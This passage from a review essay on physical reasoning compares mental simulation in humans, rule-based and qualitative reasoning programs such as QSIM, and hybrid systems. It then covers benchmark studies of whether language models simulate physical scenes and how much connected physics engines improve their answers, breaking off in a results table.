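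Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that people have two systems: abstract knowledge, which can be wrong, for drawing a path or explaining a principle, and the simulator for catching something. This fits an older finding by Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), who concluded in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments* that animated displays can bring out accurate intuitions about motion. Smith and colleagues also note that some errors do come from noise. When two balls collide, people judge which is heavier more accurately if the collision is bouncy, although the speeds alone determine the relative weight. The balls move more slowly after a less bouncy collision, and slow speeds are harder to tell apart, so a simulator that works from imprecise estimates of speed shows the same bias.

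Davis and colleagues reply that nobody has specified in advance which problems call on the simulator, and that until someone does, the theory makes no general predictions that a test could refute. This seems right about the theory as it stood in 2013. The simulator explains little if we credit it with every success and excuse it from every failure, and we can divide the pendulum results neatly between the two systems only because we already know them.

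Ethan Ludwin-Peery, Neil Bramley, Ernest Davis and Todd Gureckis found an error that the two-system reply does not cover. People sometimes judge that two events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, a mistake psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. Rollouts can't produce this error, because if a ball hits a wall and then knocks over a block in 40 runs out of 100, it knocks over the block in at least 40. People made the mistake about both towers and colliding balls, and after seeing either video clips or static pictures. The same researchers found that people struggle to keep track of ten objects and often fail to notice when one or two appear or vanish. In some cases, people imagined different parts of a scene at different moments in time.

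### Simulating part of the scene

One answer to these findings, which Ilona Bass, Kevin Smith, Elizabeth Bonawitz and Tomer Ullman proposed in 2021, is that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant to the question. This can produce the conjunction fallacy. Suppose a slow ball is rolling along a table, and a faster one is about to strike it from behind. Asked how likely the slow ball is to fall off the edge, a person may simulate that ball alone and see it stop short. Asked how likely it is that the fast ball will hit the slow one and the slow one will fall, the same person simulates both balls and sees the fall. The person then rates the two events together as more likely than the fall alone, even though each simulation is consistent. Bass and colleagues found that a model of this sort closely matched people's answers on scenarios that extended those of Ludwin-Peery and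 colleagues.

People may also simplify the objects they do include. *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 178 people watched one shape move towards another, which vanished at a known moment, and pressed a key when they thought the two had met. For the same true time of contact, they pressed about 31 milliseconds earlier when the moving shape was heading for a hollow than when it was heading for a bulge, as if they had partly filled in the hollow. Physics engines use a similar shortcut when they replace a mug with its convex hull, though the shape people use seems to lie between the true outline and the hull.

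Felix Sosa, Samuel Gershman and Ullman (2025) proposed a model that blends simulation with abstraction. In it, a person imagining a falling ball extends a straight line wherever one seems to lead to the target, and simulates the rest of the path. This saves effort but ignores some physics. Their experiments supported two predictions of the model. People took longer to answer when no straight path was available, even when a full simulation would have taken equally long in both cases, and they made the kind of mistakes that come from extending a line. Gizdov and colleagues cite this as evidence that simulation and abstraction need not be rival accounts.

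Models in which people simulate only some of the objects in a scene can fit errors that a full simulator can't. But they can fit almost any error if researchers choose the omitted objects after seeing the errors. The theory therefore needs a rule that selects the objects, and the rule must take little computation. Working out exactly which objects matter would require simulating all of them first, which would take more computation overall than a single full simulation.

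### Adding objects just in time

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose such a rule. A person does not choose the objects beforehand, but picks each one up when the imagined action reaches it. Their test case is a ball that drops through a field of fixed obstacles, and the task is to predict where it will land. The model works as follows:

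1. *Start small.* Memory holds only the ball and the floor.
2. *Simulate.* The imagined ball moves one step. The starting position and every bounce include some random error.
3. *Look ahead.* The eyes follow the imagined ball across the real picture. If an obstacle lies within a small circle around the ball, with a radius of 4% of the picture's width, the model notices it.
4. *Encode.* The obstacle goes into memory, and from then on the imagined ball can bounce off it.
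5. *Forget.* Obstacles that have not mattered for a while may drop out.
6. *Repeat* steps 2 to 5 until the ball reaches the floor.

The program runs this loop many times and averages the results to get the probability that each obstacle is in memory at the end. People's memory of the scene should show the same pattern. To test this, Chen and colleagues asked 220 people to predict where the ball would land, then tested their memory on a third of the trials. The test picture showed one obstacle both in its original position and slightly shifted, and people had to choose the original position.

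Chen and colleagues compared the just-in-time model with one by Mark Ho and colleagues (2022), in which people choose which objects to hold in memory by balancing the quality of their plan or prediction against the number of objects. In the first experiment, the two models made nearly the same predictions, and both matched people's memory well, with correlations of 0.87 for the just-in-time model and 0.82 for Ho's model. Chen and colleagues then built scenes in which the models' predictions differed. Some obstacles were certain to be hit but made no difference to which of five zones the ball would land in. Others had only an even chance of being hit, but a hit would change the zone. People should remember the obstacles that could change the zone if they store what matters for the answer, and the ones the ball is sure to hit if they follow its path. Fifty new participants remembered the ones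 it was sure to hit. With its settings unchanged, the just-in-time model had a correlation of 0.84 with their memory, while Ho's model had a correlation of −0.65, meaning that it tended to predict the opposite.

Two control experiments make it unlikely that people just remembered whatever stood out. In one, the ball passed through some obstacles, which were only part of the background, and people remembered these less well than solid ones. In the other, each scene contained a pair of teleporters, and swapping the entrance with the exit changed the ball's path but left the picture almost the same. On 69% of tests, people remembered the obstacles that the ball would hit, and they did no better than chance on the others.

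The most interesting evidence on whether people simulate at all is their memory of obstacles that didn't affect the answer. Someone who worked out the landing zone by a shortcut would have no reason to remember a bump that made no difference. This memory is evidence that people worked through intermediate states, as are their glances along a path that ball B never took.

The model also resolves part of the objection about memory, since it never needs to hold a whole cluttered scene. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this covers a limited range of cases. In their scenes, only one object moves, people know from the start which one it is, and everything remains in view. The objection still applies to the towers, because a collapse has no single object for the eyes to follow and blocks far apart can affect each other at once. The best-known evidence for a mental physics engine therefore comes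 from scenes that the best current account of how it works does not yet cover.

### How much simulation explains

Davis and colleagues conclude that simulation is at most a small part of human physical reasoning, while Battaglia and colleagues conclude that it drives people's intuitions about everyday scenes. Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of problems. Experiments like the tower studies mostly ask people to predict what objects on a screen will do over a few seconds. Many of Davis and colleagues' counterexamples involve other kinds of problems, including ones about diagrams, bicycles and cooking eggs. They agree that simulation works well for prediction when the information is complete and a good theory is available.

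Even in short prediction tasks, people do not always simulate. In one experiment, they watched a ball bounce around a table and said whether it would reach a red or a green target first. Their answers generally followed a noisy simulator. But when walls left the ball no way to reach one target without first crossing the other, people reached the answer well before the simulator did. They seem to have noticed that the path didn't matter. Battaglia and colleagues likewise found signs that people fall back on heuristics when a simulation would need too much time or precision. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation*, in which a simulator made of interacting particles matched people's predictions about pouring liquids, raises the possibility that people switch to qualitative reasoning when simulating becomes too demanding.

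When people had to work out which way the last gear in a row would turn, they began by imagining one gear after another, often using their hands. Once they noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, they used that rule instead. Schwartz and Black proposed that people simulate when a situation is new to them or when the rules they have don't fit it. In *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*, Munoz Rubke and colleagues (2025) similarly describe mechanical reasoning as a mix of simulation, beliefs about how things work, and quick heuristics.

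Nobody has measured what share of everyday physical reasoning each method accounts for, and Davis and colleagues doubt that anyone currently can. There is good evidence that people simulate when they predict the next few seconds of a scene in front of them, especially when few things move. These simulations are rough, using a few runs, simplified shapes and only some of the objects. The evidence is much weaker for problems presented in diagrams or words, where stable false beliefs explain many answers better than simulation does. The evidence falls short of the strong claim, because people also handle new situations by noticing constraints and discovering rules, but it does support the view that people turn to simulation when they have no rule. A machine that reasoned this way would need a way to decide what to simulate and when to stop.

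## How does simulation differ from inference with rules and symbols?

The people who switched from imagining the gears to using the rule that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions no longer worked out the gears' positions. They were using *rule-based inference*, which means drawing conclusions from general statements without computing a trajectory. *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (Davis, 2017) surveys a long-running version of this approach in AI, in which researchers write everyday knowledge as statements in a logical language and a program derives further statements from them.

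Suppose someone puts the mug in a box with other objects, closes the lid and shakes the box violently. Are the contents still inside? Davis and Marcus use a case like this to contrast the two methods. A rule settles the question at once:

```
if   x is inside container c at time t1
and  c stays closed from t1 to t2
and  x cannot pass through c or break it
then x is inside c at time t2
```

A simulator needs the shape, weight and springiness of every object and the exact movement of the box. It computes one collision after another until the shaking stops, then checks where everything is. More objects, odder shapes and wilder shaking all require more computation, while applying the rule still takes a single step.

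| | Simulation | Rule-based inference |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | A value for everything in the state | Any facts that meet the rule's conditions |
| Computes | A trajectory, state by state | A conclusion |
| Covers | The cases it has run | Every case in which the premises hold |

A simulator can't start with facts missing. *Situational Grounding within Multimodal Simulations* (Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy, 2019) describes a system that turns sentences into animated scenes in a game engine. The sentence "slide the block across the table" doesn't specify a speed or a direction. The engine needs both to run, so the system picks them at random. A simulator's state can be as simple as the sliding mug's two numbers, but it has to be complete at that level of detail.

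The two methods also differ in how general their answers are. If none of 10,000 random shakes throws anything out of the box, the chance of an escape is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but only for shakes like those in the sample. The rule covers every shake, including kinds nobody thought of, as long as its conditions hold. It can be hard to tell whether they do. Water soaks through a paper bag, a gorilla can break out of a balsa-wood cage, and a heavy mug might burst a cardboard box. Simulation may well be the best way to check whether the cardboard would hold.

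### Containers and towers

An eel in a closed fish tank is harder to simulate than the box. The simulation would need to include how eels swim or else make up random swimming motions, which Davis and Marcus consider clearly implausible. In another of their examples, an airline loses a locked suitcase and finds it three days later in the wrong city, battered but still locked. Nobody knows what happened to it, so there is no known sequence of events to simulate, but the owner can be sure that a shirt packed in it is still inside.

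A programmer could model the eel as a point that moves at random and can't cross the glass. Every rollout would then end inside the tank, but only because the programmer had built in the container rule. Random movement is more useful when the container has holes. In a study that Davis and Marcus describe, twelve-month-old babies watched objects bounce in such a container. A screen then hid the inside, and one object came out. The researchers' model, in which the objects moved at random, predicted how long the babies stared, and they stared longer when the exit was less likely. A rule about closed containers can't provide these probabilities.

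The container rule counts against the strong claim that methods other than simulation succeed only in familiar situations. It works for an eel, a shirt or an object nobody has seen before, in a container of glass, cloth or steel, and under any treatment that leaves the container closed. Because it holds across such a wide range of changes, it is a deep generalisation by Hitchcock and Woodward's measure. But it answers only one question. It can't be used to work out whether a mug in the box has broken, while a simulator could at least give an estimate.

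Simulation has an advantage over rules in predicting how a tower of blocks will fall. Each of the ten blocks in Battaglia and colleagues' towers can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so there are 60 quantities to track. A program has to compute them together because every block can affect every other. A plain column of blocks stands if, at every joint, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the area of contact, but no comparably short rule predicts where the blocks will land. Whether simulation is needed still depends on the question, since a child about to knock the tower down only needs to know that it will fall with a lot of noise.

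Rules are also hard to write. *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems* (Johnston and Williams, 2007) discusses a benchmark problem in which a cook cracks an egg on the rim of a bowl and drops the contents in. Three earlier solutions used formal logic, and Morgenstern, who was among those who worked on them, wrote about how hard it was to describe in logic how the liquid flows out of the egg. In a simulation, the flow follows from gravity and the laws of motion. Davis and Marcus concede that rule-based systems have had only limited success with physical reasoning and few practical applications.

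### Coarse futures

*Qualitative reasoning* falls between simulating a full trajectory and inferring only a conclusion. It follows a situation through time, but uses coarse values such as rising, steady or falling instead of numbers. De Kleer and Brown (1984), in *A qualitative physics based on confluences*, aimed for a physics far simpler than classical physics that would still keep important distinctions, such as whether something oscillates. Forbus (1984), in *Qualitative Process Theory*, points out that people can conclude a lot from very little information. For example, people know that water heated in a sealed container may boil, and that the container may explode if the heating continues, without knowing the amount of water or the strength of the container.

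Benjamin Kuipers turned the idea into a program called QSIM, and the sliding mug shows how it works. The program describes the mug's position only as "between the start and the edge, and increasing", and its speed as "above zero, and decreasing". The edge and zero speed are *landmarks*, values at which something important changes. For each quantity, the program lists every value it could take next, given that a quantity that changes smoothly can't jump over a landmark. It then throws out the combinations that break the model's constraints, such as any in which friction speeds the mug up. The mug has three possible futures:

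1. *It stops short.* The speed reaches zero while the mug is still on its way to the edge.
2. *It stops at the edge.* The speed reaches zero just as the mug's centre arrives there.
3. *It goes over.* The mug's centre reaches the edge with some speed left.

Kuipers (2001) gives an example with the same structure in *Qualitative Simulation*. Water runs from a full tank through a thin channel into an empty one. The second tank may end up partly full or exactly full, or it may overflow and burst.

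In an earlier paper also called *Qualitative Simulation*, Kuipers (1986) proved that the program predicts every behaviour that a real system fitting the description could show. The three futures therefore cover any mug, any push towards the edge, and even a table that is rougher in some places than in others. But the list does not include how far the mug slides or how likely it is to fall, and it is the same for a gentle nudge as for a hard shove.

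In the later version of the method, the user can shorten the list by giving each landmark an interval that contains its true value. The program then removes any future that would need a value outside its interval. Suppose the edge is 0.40 metres away and the friction coefficient is between 0.25 and 0.35, as in the earlier example. At 1.2 metres per second the mug must slide between 0.21 and 0.29 metres, so only the first future remains. At 1.7 metres per second it must slide between 0.42 and 0.59 metres, so it goes over the edge. At 1.5 metres per second it could slide between 0.33 and 0.46 metres, so all three futures remain. These results hold for every friction value in the interval, whereas a batch of rollouts would have tried only some of them. But the intervals don't give probabilities, such as the 37% chance of a fall that the rollouts gave at 1.5 metres per second.

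Landmarks need to be values at which behaviour changes. Forbus gives the example of a pan of water on a stove, with the water somewhere between 70 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit. Widening that interval to 85 degrees does not change what may be happening in the pan, but widening it to 220 does, because the water may then be boiling. Labels such as "warm" and "very warm" would be just as coarse but would not mark any such change.

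### Impossible futures, and too many of them

The list can also contain futures that could never happen. A block bouncing on a spring without friction, for example, returns to the same point every time because its energy is conserved. A program that only compares each state with the next has no record of that energy, so it also lists futures in which the bounces grow or shrink. The simple Euler simulation of a pendulum made a similar error, but it predicted only the impossible motion, whereas the qualitative program lists the true one as well. Kuipers later added energy checks that can remove such futures from some models, but they can't remove every impossible future. Yilmaz and Say, in *Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation*, start from a proof that no program with QSIM's vocabulary can list every real future without sometimes adding an impossible one, and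 show that several narrower vocabularies have the same defect.

As a result, a qualitative program can show that an event is impossible, while a rollout can show that it is possible. If the mug falls in none of the futures that the qualitative program lists, it can't fall, provided the model is right. If it falls in one of them, that future may be spurious. A single rollout that ends in a fall shows that the mug could fall, provided the model is right, but a million rollouts without a fall don't show that it couldn't.

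The other weakness is that the list of predictions can become very long. *Qualitative Simulation and Related Approaches for the Analysis of Dynamical Systems*, a review of the field, names spurious predictions and the explosion in the number of predictions as the two problems that have seriously compromised the method's use in science and engineering. If ten blocks fall from a tower and the model doesn't fix the order in which they land, there are more than 3.6 million possible orders. Kuipers describes techniques that avoid ordering events in parts of a system that don't affect each other, and believes they have solved the problem in principle. These techniques would help much less with a collapsing tower, because its blocks do affect each other.

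The benchmark in *MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026) tests whether reasoners can distinguish what may happen from what must happen. Gusicuma and Freitas built a qualitative simulator for 18 mechanisms, with electrical, thermal and moving parts, and used it to generate 1,120 questions. Some ask whether a described sequence of events is possible, and one matching path through the simulator's states is enough to show that it is. Others ask whether an effect always follows, and one counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't, though finding one may require searching many transitions (3,888 in one example).

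GPT-5.5, the strongest of the nine language models tested, answered 60.9% of all questions correctly, but only 36.0% of those about possibility and 23.1% of those about necessity. The necessity score understates the model's performance, because each question groups several claims and counts as correct only if every answer is right. The model got 65.6% of the individual claims right, while giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%. Its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% on the simplest group of questions to 38.0% on the most complex. An ordinary symbolic program that read the same text answered every question correctly. It runs the same reasoning code that produced the answer key, so its score shows that the questions contain all the information needed to answer them, but not that the key is right. The language models had to answer without tools, so their scores don't show how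 well they would do with access to such a program.

Gusicuma and Freitas also checked their simulator against 72 numerical simulations of the same mechanisms and found no contradiction in 341 situations that came up in those runs. But as they note, a finite number of runs can't confirm that something is possible if it never happened in any of them.

### Twelve challenges for simulation

Davis and Marcus use their containers in a larger argument that simulation can't be a general method of physical reasoning, because it runs into twelve challenges. Two of these concern information. Someone on the way to buy a dining table knows they won't be able to carry it home on foot, although they haven't chosen a table and so have no particular one to simulate. In other cases the missing information is non-physical, such as how accurate a baseball pitcher is. A simulation of a pitch that starts from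 rough estimates of speed and angle will give the ball little chance of arriving anywhere near the batter. Someone who knows the pitcher's accuracy will predict the pitch much better.

Four challenges concern the choice of an idealisation, a simplified version of the situation that keeps what matters. A physics student treats a weight on a string as a point that moves along a circle. This is easy to compute and quite accurate, but only if the string stays taut, which the student has to know beforehand. The string could also go slack, snap, tangle, twist or knot, and few if any engines cover more than the first two. Some processes, such as cutting different materials with household tools, are hard to model well at all. In others, such as rolling dice, a tiny difference at the start changes the outcome. A simulator also can't detect when its output is absurd. When two researchers tested seven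 physics engines, all seven predicted that three spheres dropped exactly on top of each other would form a stack.

A step-by-step simulation can need a huge number of steps to reach a simple conclusion. If you look up at the North Star and close your eyes, you stop seeing it. To derive this by following light from the star, a simulator would have to cover 433 years in steps short enough to detect an eyelid a millimetre thick, or about 4 × 10²¹ steps. In practically all of them, the light moves through empty space. A program could compute only the moments when something interesting happens, but then most of the work goes into deciding which moments those are. Forbus similarly complained in 1984 that the work in a step-by-step simulation depends on the length of the steps, not on how complicated the behaviour is.

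Three challenges are problems of relevance. If someone drops a block on one of two towers that stand well apart, any onlooker can see that the other won't be affected, but a basic engine recomputes all the forces in it at every step. Engines that skip resting bodies avoid this waste in easy cases. Forbus offers a more general principle, taken from the AI researcher Patrick Hayes, that things can interact only if the regions of space and time they occupy meet. Someone building a clock in the basement can therefore ignore the furnace in the corner unless it explodes.

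The last challenge is that many tasks aren't predictions. When a bucket drips slowly from the bottom, people conclude that it has a small hole. A simulator could reach that conclusion only if another program proposed different damaged buckets for it to try. Johnston and Williams, in *Autonomous Learning of Commonsense Simulations*, make the same point with spilled milk, since nobody can simulate the spill backwards to find out who dropped the carton. Comparisons can also be easier without simulation. One can know that the heavier of two objects is harder to lift without knowing what either weighs.

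### Sampling and coarser models

Defenders of simulation can answer much of this criticism by running many rollouts. Random shifts topple the stack of spheres and give a sensible estimate of one in six for each face of the die. A program could even handle the dining table, though slowly, by sampling tables from a catalogue and simulating the trip home with each one. Knowledge about the pitcher can be included as a distribution over where the ball arrives, but the prediction then comes from that knowledge, and the physics contributes little.

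The reply fails when there is no catalogue to draw from. Davis and Marcus imagine finding an oddly shaped green object on a beach, with white stuff in a hollow at the top. Nobody could give probabilities for what it is made of, but anyone can be confident that lifting it won't send the white stuff twenty feet into the air. If the object has sharp edges, it is probably stiff enough to keep its shape in the hand. Davis and Marcus's doubt about representing ignorance by probabilities matters most in cases like this. I think it is their strongest objection, because faster computers and better physics wouldn't resolve it.

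Coarser models mainly reduce computation and the effort of building the model. For the egg problem, Johnston and Williams built an eggshell out of 60 balls joined by 90 rods that snap when overstretched. When the simulated egg dropped onto a table, a crack appeared and spread along the shell, though nobody had written a rule about cracks. To simulate a chocolate egg, a user changes the shell's material and deletes the yolk and white. Johnston and Williams had no standard way to measure whether their simulation was better than the logical solutions, and their main evidence is a picture of the cracked shell. A coarse model also needs a value for everything in it, so missing information is still a problem. Qualitative models with intervals handle missing information better because they can leave a value open and still cover every possibility.

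### Joining simulation and logic

Programs that combine the methods are nearly as old as the methods themselves. *Multiple Representations of Knowledge in a Mechanics Problem-Solver* (de Kleer, 1977) presented NEWTON, which solved simple mechanics problems, such as a block sliding on a roller-coaster track. NEWTON first worked out the possible motions qualitatively and used equations only if these did not settle the question. FROB (Forbus, 1983) reasoned about bouncing balls. It used an exact diagram to divide space into regions and listed the kinds of motion that could follow each other. If a user added that the ball would never reach a certain place, FROB could work out what this ruled out, including some collisions.

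Johnston and Williams's system, Comirit, joins logic to numerical simulation. In their worked example, a household robot has to move a one-kilogram object across a table. It can push for one second, either softly with a force of 1 newton or hard with 2, and a speed of 1.5 metres per second or more is unsafe. The program proceeds as follows:

1. *List the facts.* They include the statement that the robot will push softly or hard, and the requirement that the movement be safe.
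2. *Apply definitions.* "Safe" becomes "speed below 1.5".
3. *Split the cases.* The program opens one branch for the soft push and one for the hard push, and fills in the force for each.
4. *Simulate.* No logical rule applies any more, because none of them connects force with speed. The simulator runs each branch forward and returns speeds of 1 and 2 metres per second.
5. *Close contradictions.* A speed of 2 conflicts with the limit, so the program discards the hard push. The soft push remains as the answer.

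Johnston and Williams use one line of arithmetic as the simulation here to keep the example short, but a real simulation can replace it. They model a mug of coffee as many small masses joined by stiff rods, and a simple routine labels the result "broken" if a rod has snapped or "mess" if coffee has left the mug. The logic handles the word "or", the definition of safety, and the search for an action that meets a goal, which a simulator can't do, while the simulator supplies the numbers. However, Comirit can choose only among the pushes that someone has listed, and its prediction for each push can be no more accurate than the single simulation run it is based on.

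Combining logic and simulation was the difficult step. Johnston and Williams found that the usual ways of connecting separate modules produced systems too complex to maintain, so they treated logic and simulation as two operations on the same set of possible worlds. Logic divides the set and removes worlds that contradict themselves, and simulation works out what happens next in the worlds that remain.

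Rules can also check a simulator's output. Davis and Marcus mention several systems that use qualitative reasoning to reject simulation results that make no physical sense. Such a check could catch errors that a program limited to simulation has no independent way to detect, such as one compact disc passing through another or a can suddenly leaving a basket at 22 metres per second.

### Someone has to set the simulation up

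These hybrids still leave open where the model comes from. Davis and Marcus argue that choosing the simplifications and judging the output can be much harder than running the simulation, and that both require a different kind of physical reasoning. One of their examples is an encyclopedia passage about horned lizards, which press their flat bodies to the ground and so cast almost no shadow. A reader could simulate the sunlight, but the passage doesn't mention predators. The reader has to think of one to see why the missing shadow matters, and has to do so before simulating a hunt.

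Chen and colleagues' just-in-time model partly answers Davis and Marcus, who found it hard to imagine that the process of leaving out irrelevant obstacles could be part of the simulation itself. In this model it is, but the researchers had already decided which object moves (the ball) and what to predict (its landing place). An agent in a kitchen would have to make those decisions too, though it might do so by habit or learned association rather than by explicit rules. The argument therefore shows that simulation needs help, but not that the help must come from logic.

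### Matching the method to the question

Simulation works well for prediction when the information is complete and the theory is good. Davis and Marcus add that the scales must not be extreme. Questions such as how far the mug will slide, how likely it is to fall or how its pieces will scatter often meet these conditions, at least after someone has measured the table.

Rules suit questions about what can never happen or what must always happen, because a rule covers every case that meets its conditions. They also suit comparisons, such as whether a harder push could ever shorten the slide. Qualitative reasoning is best when the numbers are missing and the full range of outcomes matters, for instance when deciding whether to guard against a fall at all. It works well for machines with few parts. Several companies have used a qualitative reasoning system for years to trace the effects of faults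 in car electrics.

Explaining something that has already happened often takes more than one method. Someone who finds a broken mug and a puddle under the table can't run the scene backwards to find the cause. They can use general knowledge to guess that the mug slid off or that a cat knocked it down, and to rule out physically impossible causes. A simulation can then test whether a slide at any reasonable speed would have left the pieces where they were found.

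## Do language models simulate physical situations, and does a simulator help them?

A language model learns by predicting the next word in text. Nobody gives it a physics engine or physical rules, so whatever it knows about how objects behave must come from this training. It may have learned rules of thumb and memorised examples. It may also have learned to track the state of a situation, because that would help it predict how a description continues. To find out, researchers change details that should affect the result of a simulation but not of a rule of thumb, and check whether the model's answers change.

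### Counting pulleys

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, borrowed their method from the pulley studies of human reasoning. They asked models for a system's *mechanical advantage*, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 2, a person pulls half as hard but pulls in twice as much rope. The models received each diagram as source code in a drawing language, not as a picture. The code gave the coordinates of every rope, wheel and weight, and the models had to work out from these which rope ran over which wheel.

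In Study 1, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, estimated the mechanical advantage of pulley systems in 810 diagrams, where the true value ranged from 1 to 5. Robertson and Wolff included wheels that only redirect the rope, so that counting wheels would not give the answer, and parts that were not connected to the system. The models were right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five values. Their estimates rose with the true value, and they ignored irrelevant details such as the rope's thickness and the ceiling's height. But the number of pulleys predicted their estimates best. After Robertson and Wolff controlled for visible features like this one, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose with the true value. The models seem mostly to have counted pulleys, which is a fair rule of thumb because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater advantage.

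Study 2 tested whether the models had any grasp of the layout. Robertson and Wolff paired each of 30 working pulley systems with a random arrangement of the same parts and asked which had the greater mechanical advantage. The models picked the working system 81% of the time on average. Claude 3 Opus did best, at 92%, and GPT-4o did worst, at 71%, although it had been the most accurate in Study 1. The explanations often did not fit the diagrams. GPT-4, for example, justified a correct choice by stating that the working system had more pulleys, when both had three.

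In Study 3, the faulty systems looked orderly, with connected ropes and wheels, but pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o picked the working system 55% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 46%, so together they did no better than chance. GPT-4o's small lead over chance was probably luck. Each pair appeared in both left-right orders, and a model that could tell which system worked should have done about equally well on a pair in either order, but neither model did.

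Study 3 is the best evidence that these models were not simulating. Anyone who imagined pulling the rope and followed the force from wheel to wheel would notice that the weight stays put, but counting pulleys gives the same number for both systems. The models may instead have failed earlier, by misreading the coordinates. Robertson and Wolff did not test people on the same code, which most people would also find hard to read.

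### Gears, liquids and colliding objects

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used pictures so that the models didn't have to read code. They gave 155 questions about mechanical situations to 26 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and to nine college students. On pulleys, the students were right almost 90% of the time and the models about half the time. Larger models did better overall, but on gears and liquids the models' accuracy stayed close to chance regardless of size. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models can't simulate, and that the largest ones do well on pulleys because educational materials contain many similar problems.

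The gear results are weaker evidence than the liquid results that language models lack a simulator. People can solve gear problems with a rule, so a model that fails may lack the rule rather than a simulator. The comparison also favours the students, because the researchers revised questions that too few students could answer within 90 seconds.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at a related task. CLEVRER is a set of questions about computer-generated videos in which simple coloured objects slide and collide. Some questions ask which earlier events led to an outcome, some ask what will happen next, and some ask what would have happened without one of the objects. Each question has several options, and a model gets credit only if it judges all of them correctly. *Asking the World* reports that GPT-4o answered 27.3% of the questions correctly and OpenAI's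 later GPT-5.5 answered 67.2%, compared with 11.3% for random guessing.

GPT-5.5 was weakest on the counterfactual questions. It judged 76.7% of the individual options correctly when asked what would have happened without an object, compared with 90.7% when asked what would happen next. Guessing would give about 50% in both cases. A system can often predict the next collision by extending the objects' current paths, but to say what would have happened without one of them, it has to replace the later part of the video with a different course of events. The gap is what one would expect if GPT-5.5 extends visible motion better than it replays altered scenes, though one can't tell from the answers alone how it reaches them.

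### Imagined pictures that don't affect the answer

Some researchers have tried to get language models to simulate situations by making them represent the intermediate states. A model can describe these states in its *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text it writes before it answers. *Mind's Eye of LLMs* (2024) prompted GPT-4 to visualise the situation in text as it reasoned. Language models given this prompt did better on the study's spatial tasks than models that can process images.

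Newer models can produce image-like states between passages of text, which looks more like imagining, but these states matter to an answer only if later steps depend on them. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) disturbed the states and found little effect on what followed. It attributes this to training, which rewards a model for predicting the right text. The model can usually do that from the question and its own earlier words, so it learns to ignore the states. The paper proposes AnchorSim, which compares the model's predictions with and without the states during training and encourages them to differ. *MentisOculi* (2026) tests whether leading models can form a visual representation and manipulate it repeatedly to reach a goal. It likewise concludes that they can generate images but do not yet reason well with them.

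In a rollout, a change to one state carries through to the end. If someone moves a mug ten centimetres halfway through a simulation, it comes to rest somewhere else. So if a chain of pictures can be altered without changing the answer, the pictures illustrate the reasoning but don't simulate the situation.

Models do benefit from a separate simulator. *MindJourney* (2025) connected four vision-language models to a learned world model that generated views of a scene from other positions. All four improved on spatial questions without further training.

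### Six steps from a question to a simulated answer

Spatial questions need only new views of a fixed scene, while questions about collisions need a simulator that computes motion. Suppose someone films a game of billiards and asks what would have happened without the brown ball. A model with access to a physics engine can answer in six steps:

1. *Identify the objects.* Find the balls and the table edges, and follow each ball from frame to frame.
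2. *Choose a physical model.* Treat the balls as rigid, or as soft if they visibly deform.
3. *Fit the parameters.* Search for values of friction, bounciness and so on that make the simulated balls move like the filmed ones.
4. *Run.* Simulate the filmed game and compare it with the video. If they still differ, go back to an earlier step.
5. *Intervene.* Remove the brown ball, keep everything else, and run the simulation again.
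6. *Read off the answer.* Check which balls collided and where they ended up.

Steps 3, 5 and 6 correspond to Pearl's recipe for counterfactuals.

An early system, *Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022; not the later *Mind's Eye of LLMs*), turned a written physics question into code, ran the code in the physics simulator MuJoCo and added the result to the language model's prompt. Across 39 kinds of question on topics such as free fall and friction, this raised accuracy by an average of 27.9 percentage points without worked examples in the prompt and 46.0 with a few. Small models with the simulator matched models a hundred times their size without it. The questions described each situation in words, so the system did not have to interpret video, and it ran the simulator only once per question.

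In *PhysMent*, Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026) had seven models run their own experiments in 105 MuJoCo scenes, using 26 tools for pushing objects, measuring them, adding new ones and letting time pass. In one task, the model must work out which of several spheres is hollow from the way they roll. The models had 5 to 20 rounds and answered 25% to 67% of the tasks correctly, depending on the model and the number of rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 30% with 5 rounds to 67% with 20, while GPT-5.5 stayed at about 50%.

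Most models did worst on tasks that involved only one physical concept but required a long experiment, in which each measurement determines the next. In one scene, the model should have tilted a slope step by step until an object began to slide, but it read the slope's current angle and submitted that after two of its five rounds. Some of the errors counted against the models were mistakes in the automatic marking, which rejected 150 correct answers for reasons such as rounding differently from the reference.

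*Asking the World* (September 2026) covers all six steps, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash to direct them. In the modelling stage, Gemini runs other networks to outline and track objects, assigns each object a type (rigid, soft, cloth, rope or fluid), and starts the parameter search. It can then compare the simulated motion with the video and revise its choices. In one example, it switched from a rigid body to a soft body because the object bent. In the probing stage, each intervention runs in a separate copy of the fitted world that keeps its parameters, so several what-if questions can start from the same reconstruction.

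### How much the simulator adds

*Asking the World* reports results on CLEVRER and on ContPhy, a set of questions about videos of fluids, cloth, ropes and soft balls. The table gives the percentage of questions each system answered correctly.

| | Gemini 3 Flash alone | GPT-5.5 alone | Asking the World |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CLEVRER, all questions** | 34.3 | 67.2 | 80.8 |
| Causes of an outcome | 50.3 | 77.2 | 83.9 |
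| Predictions | 42.7 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| Counterfactuals | 16.6 | 51.3 | 75.2 |
| **ContPhy, all questions** | 42.5 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| Physical properties | 60.0 | 75.5 | 81.7 |
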